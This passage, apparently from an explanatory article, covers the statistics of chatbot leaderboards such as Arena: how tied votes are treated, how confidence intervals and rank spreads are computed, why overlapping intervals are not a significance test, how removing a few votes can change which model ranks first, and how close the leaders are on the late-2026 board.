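| Half-wins, as 100 ordinary votes | 0.201 | 0.201 | 1.00 | 35 ± 68 |
| Half-wins, sandwich estimate | 0.201 | 0.168 | 1.20 | 35 ± 57 |
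| Rao–Kupper | 0.221 | 0.185 | 1.19 | 38 ± 63 |

All four intervals include zero, so the votes don't show which model is better. If the shares stayed the same, the lead would become significant at about 270 votes with the ties discarded or with the sandwich estimate, and at about 385 with the ordinary formula for half-wins. That formula would be right if the 30 undecided voters had been forced to choose and had flipped coins, so a developer who forces a choice may need more than 100 extra votes.

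Entering each tie twice, once as a win and once as a loss, can instead overstate confidence. The 100 votes become 200 rows, and software that treats the rows as independent gives a standard error of 0.142 and a ratio of 1.41. The score is still correct, but the extra confidence comes only from counting every vote twice.

### Why a narrower interval isn't stronger evidence

The half-win interval is 30% narrower than the interval with ties discarded, but the gap is 30% smaller too. When two models are close, the compression described earlier multiplies the gap by about $1-t$, where $t$ is the share of ties. It multiplies the sandwich standard error by the same factor:

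$$\underbrace{\frac{2}{\sqrt{n(1-t)}}}_{\text{ties discarded}} \times (1-t) = \underbrace{2\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{n}}}_{\text{half-wins}}$$

The ratio of the gap to its error therefore stays the same. A leaderboard may have narrower intervals because it collected more votes, or only because its scale is compressed.

Ties do add evidence about the size of a difference. In the earlier record of 40 wins, 30 losses and 930 ties, the half-win lead is 3 points with an interval of about ±6, and the ratio is still 1.20. The additional 900 ties don't help determine which model is ahead, but they show that the two models are within about 10 points of each other on the half-win scale. With the ties discarded, the interval would run from 32 points behind to 132 ahead. Someone choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one might care more about the half-win result.

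### How Arena computes its intervals

Arena's earlier ratings code used the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted scores form the interval. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes cutting the run time from 19 minutes to 8 seconds, partly by grouping identical votes and drawing only how often each kind appears. For two models, each repetition then needs only the numbers of wins, losses and ties. Like the sandwich estimate, the bootstrap measures the spread from the data, and the two give nearly the same standard error here.

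The platform's paper, *Chatbot Arena*, compared the bootstrap and the sandwich in a simulation in 2024 and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. But the public code apparently kept the bootstrap for some time, since researchers still called the leaderboard's intervals bootstrap intervals in 2025. Arena introduced intervals based on the central limit theorem in July 2025, according to its changelog, and LMArena says its Arena-Rank package calculates them with a closed formula.

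LMArena's package documentation lists a variance beside each rating, so the formula can be checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and adding and subtracting 1.96 times that from the rating gives the listed interval of 1,117.61 to 1,130.53. The documentation doesn't state whether the variance is the sandwich estimate.

Two of Arena's current boards suggest that it uses the sandwich estimate for its intervals. Arena publishes its text leaderboard both with and without ties. In mid-November 2026, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had an interval of ±10 from 4,273 votes on the main board and ±13 from 3,309 votes on the board without ties. If the main board treated ties as ordinary votes, removing them should have widened the interval only to about ±11. The sandwich estimate predicts about ±13.

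Intervals also depend on how the leaderboard weights its votes. According to Arena's changelog, giving extra weight to battles between models that rarely meet widens the intervals and produces more ties in the ranking. Suppose a new model has 5,000 votes against one opponent and 50 against another, and both opponents' scores are known. If every vote has equal weight, the standard error is about 5 points. If each opponent has equal weight, it is about 25, because the 50 votes count as much as the 5,000.

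### A tied vote and a tie in the ranking

A tie in the ranking, unlike a tied vote, means that the votes don't establish which model is better. Either can occur without the other. If 70 people compare two models and split 40 to 30 with no tied votes, the models are tied in the ranking. If 100,000 people vote and 90,000 call a tie, while the rest split 5,500 to 4,500, the first model leads by 3.5 points with an interval of ±0.7, so the ranking can separate the two with great confidence.

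Arena publishes two figures for each model's place. The raw rank is the model's position when the scores are sorted, with no shared places. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit}\}$$

$$\text{worst rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit}\}$$

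A model's best rank is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's true score were at the bottom of its own. Its worst rank is the rank it would have in the reverse case.

The earlier method in *Chatbot Arena* used only the first formula, so each model appeared at its best possible rank and several could share first place.

LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank lists the ten highest-rated models in a public set of 140,000 votes. The two formulas give these spreads for those models. Including models outside the top ten could make some of the worst ranks even lower.

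| Raw rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread among these ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gemini-2.5-pro | 1,124.1 | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 1–1 |
| 2 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1,097.9 | 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 | 2–6 |
| 3 | grok-4-0709 | 1,093.3 | 1,078.4 to 1,108.3 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3-2025-04-16 | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9 to 1,085.9 | 2–9 |
| 5 | chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1,078.1 | 1,071.3 to 1,084.9 | 2–9 |
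| 6 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1,074.8 | 1,064.6 to 1,085.1 | 2–10 |
| 7 | deepseek-r1-0528 | 1,074.5 | 1,067.2 to 1,081.8 | 3–10 |
| 8 | grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1,071.3 | 1,063.7 to 1,078.9 | 3–10 |
| 9 | llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental | 1,067.2 | 1,059.4 to 1,075.0 | 4–10 |
| 10 | gemini-2.5-flash | 1,061.3 | 1,055.3 to 1,067.2 | 6–10 |

Only first place is certain by this method. The second-placed model could be sixth, mostly because its interval is wide, and the sixth could be second.

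Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a very loose definition. The second model (spread 2–6) and the tenth (6–10) are tied under this rule because both spreads include rank 6, even though the models' intervals are almost 15 points apart.

### Why overlapping intervals aren't a test

Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly, because their errors are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at the same time. If two ratings have independent errors and the same standard error $s$, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, not $2s$. The difference is significant when it exceeds

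$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,s = 2.77\,s$$

but the intervals stop overlapping only when it exceeds

$$2 \times 1.96\,s = 3.92\,s$$

A difference that falls between these two values passes the test even though the intervals overlap. Requiring that the intervals not overlap amounts to testing at a level of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

In the table, the intervals for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 and o3 overlap between 1,082.0 and 1,085.9. The two ratings differ by 18.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 8.8, so the ratings are 2.1 standard errors apart, which is significant at the 5% level.

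The errors aren't quite independent, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates all the scores together. A proper test uses the variance of the difference:

$$\text{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

The covariance depends on how often the two models were compared with each other and how many opponents they shared. A leaderboard that prints one interval per model doesn't show this covariance. The intervals also depend on how the software fixes the scale. If it fixes one reference model's score, that score has no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a difference from the reference.

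### What changes with many models

Testing many pairs produces false differences. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce two or three false differences on average. Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap would reduce this to about one in every four such leaderboards, which partly makes up for the rule being too strict for a single pair.

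Arena-Rank's 95% confidence level applies to each model's interval separately, so on a board with 427 models, about 21 intervals would be expected to miss the true score. A rank spread is based on comparing all the intervals, so these misses can make it wrong too.

*Chatbot Arena* dealt with this by constructing a joint confidence set, which has a 95% chance of containing all the scores together. Ranks calculated from it guarantee, at that level of confidence, that no model is ranked worse than it should be. However, the intervals are much wider. For ten models, the method's chi-squared formula extends each one by 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96, which would widen gemini-2.5-pro's spread in the table from 1–1 to 1–3.

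The guarantee doesn't apply to Arena-Rank's output, because the printed intervals extend only 1.96 standard errors.

The model in first place tends to owe its rank partly to luck. If ten equally good models each had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would on average be 7.7 points above the truth and 2.7 points above the second highest. A leaderboard would therefore often show a new model with a small lead even if the models were equal.

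### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how many votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its leader. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and fitted the scores again to check that the order changed. The method can miss such changes, but the second fit confirmed every one they reported.

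In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7b (45th). Without them, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. (The paper contradicts itself about which model was first, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

Upsets like these matter most because a vote's influence is proportional to the difference between its result and the predicted score. For a strong model with a 95% expected score, a tie counted as half a win therefore lowers its rating almost half as much as a loss.

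For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one such loss raises the score by roughly 0.2 Elo points, so removing two can change the order only if the leaders are less than half a point apart. That gap is too small to trust anyway, which makes the two-vote result less worrying than it sounds. As a harder test, Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with ranks that allow for uncertainty. These ranks are based on bootstrap intervals, so several models can share first place, and any model joining or leaving that group counted as a change. They also removed 1% of the votes at random 100 times and recorded how often the leader stayed the same.

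| Votes from | Total votes | Removals that change the top score | Removals that change the interval-based first place | Same leader after random removal of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | 100% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 100% |

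Allowing for uncertainty made first place much harder to change on most boards. On Search Arena, first place became easier to change, presumably because a model whose interval just missed the leader's needed only a small shift in the votes to tie with it. Removing 1.5% of the votes changed even the most stable crowdsourced board.

Confidence intervals show how much the scores would move with another random sample of votes. Targeted removal shows whether a conclusion depends on a few unusual votes, which can be true even when the confidence intervals support it. Huang and colleagues argue that targeted removal is useful because the same people may vote repeatedly on similar prompts, so Arena votes aren't a clean random sample.

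One suggested explanation for MT-Bench's greater stability is that experts judged carefully written questions. But it compares only six models, and wider gaps between them would also make its ranking more stable. Rankings outside language models can be fragile too. In NBA data, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

### When the ranking method changes the order

Confidence intervals describe the uncertainty within one ranking method, and switching methods can move models by more than the intervals suggest. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes covering 57 models: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain, in which imaginary walkers move between models and tend to end up at the winners. Rank correlations between pairs of methods were as low as 0.74, and the correlation between Bradley–Terry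 and Glicko was 0.81. On a smaller set of 11 models with about the same number of matches each, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, so much of the disagreement seems to come from uneven numbers of votes.

Elo was the least stable. Its ratings depend on the order of the votes, so they are usually averaged over many random orders. Daynauth and colleagues found that the rankings still hadn't settled after 1,000 orders, and that they also changed with the step size $K$. These rankings came from the smaller set, which has about 520 votes per model. With that many votes, each rating has an interval of roughly ±30 points, so even a perfectly stable method would often put neighboring models in the wrong order.

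They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for most others, but their test results were mixed. When one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order most often, in 77% of cases compared with 68% for Elo. But Elo predicted held-out results best, with a score of 0.90 compared with 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. Some of those groups of three probably include pairs with very few votes, so their order in the data is partly due to chance.

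### Who leads the current board?

Arena's text leaderboard for mid-November 2026 shows these rules in practice. The names come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, and the rank spreads come from Arena. The last two columns come from the leaderboard that excludes ties.

| Raw rank | Model | Score, all votes | Rank spread | Score, ties excluded | Rank spread, ties excluded |
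|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 1–3 | 1,550 ± 13 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 1–3 | 1,547 ± 7 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 1–8 | 1,533 ± 8 | 1–7 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 3–10 | 1,526 ± 8 | 3–11 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 3–10 | 1,523 ± 5 | 3–11 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 3–11 | 1,522 ± 4 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 3–14 | 1,520 ± 7 | 3–14 |
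| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 3–14 | 1,519 ± 5 | 4–13 |

Excluding ties removed 23–26% of each model's votes. The gap between first and eighth place grew from 25 points to 31 and the intervals widened, but the eight models stayed in the same order and their rank spreads hardly changed.

The number of models that might be first depends on the criterion. Three have a rank spread that includes first place. Under Arena's rule that overlapping rank spreads mean a tie, Gemini 4 Carbon is tied with all seven others, because all eight spreads include third place. A direct test that assumes independent errors leaves only the two Gemini models as candidates, because Muse Wonder is 2.8 standard errors behind Gemini 4 Argon. By the same test, Carbon has about a three in four chance of being better than Argon.

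None of these criteria separates the five Claude models, which are within six points of one another.

Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of 50.6%, a difference few users would notice. Even with about 22,000 head-to-head votes between the two models, a test would detect a lead this small only half the time.

Boards for particular kinds of prompts have fewer votes and much wider spreads. On one such Arena board, the leader has only 605 votes and an interval of ±25. The third-place model has a spread of 1–11, and the eighth-place model has one of 3–30.

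New models also change the rankings quickly. By 22 November, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and Carbon's lead over Argon had grown to 7 points. Gemini 4 Neon had joined in third place with 1,512 points. Based on the intervals in IT之家's table for the last full week of November, four models could be first instead of three.

A small lead on a leaderboard can disappear quickly. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,838 ± 21 points from 1,215 votes on Arena's front-end coding board, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,815 ± 12. IT之家 called the 23-point lead a clear advantage, although it was 1.9 standard errors if the errors were independent. Two weeks later, Fable 5.2 had 2,159 votes and led by 2 points, and IT之家 treated the two models as tied.
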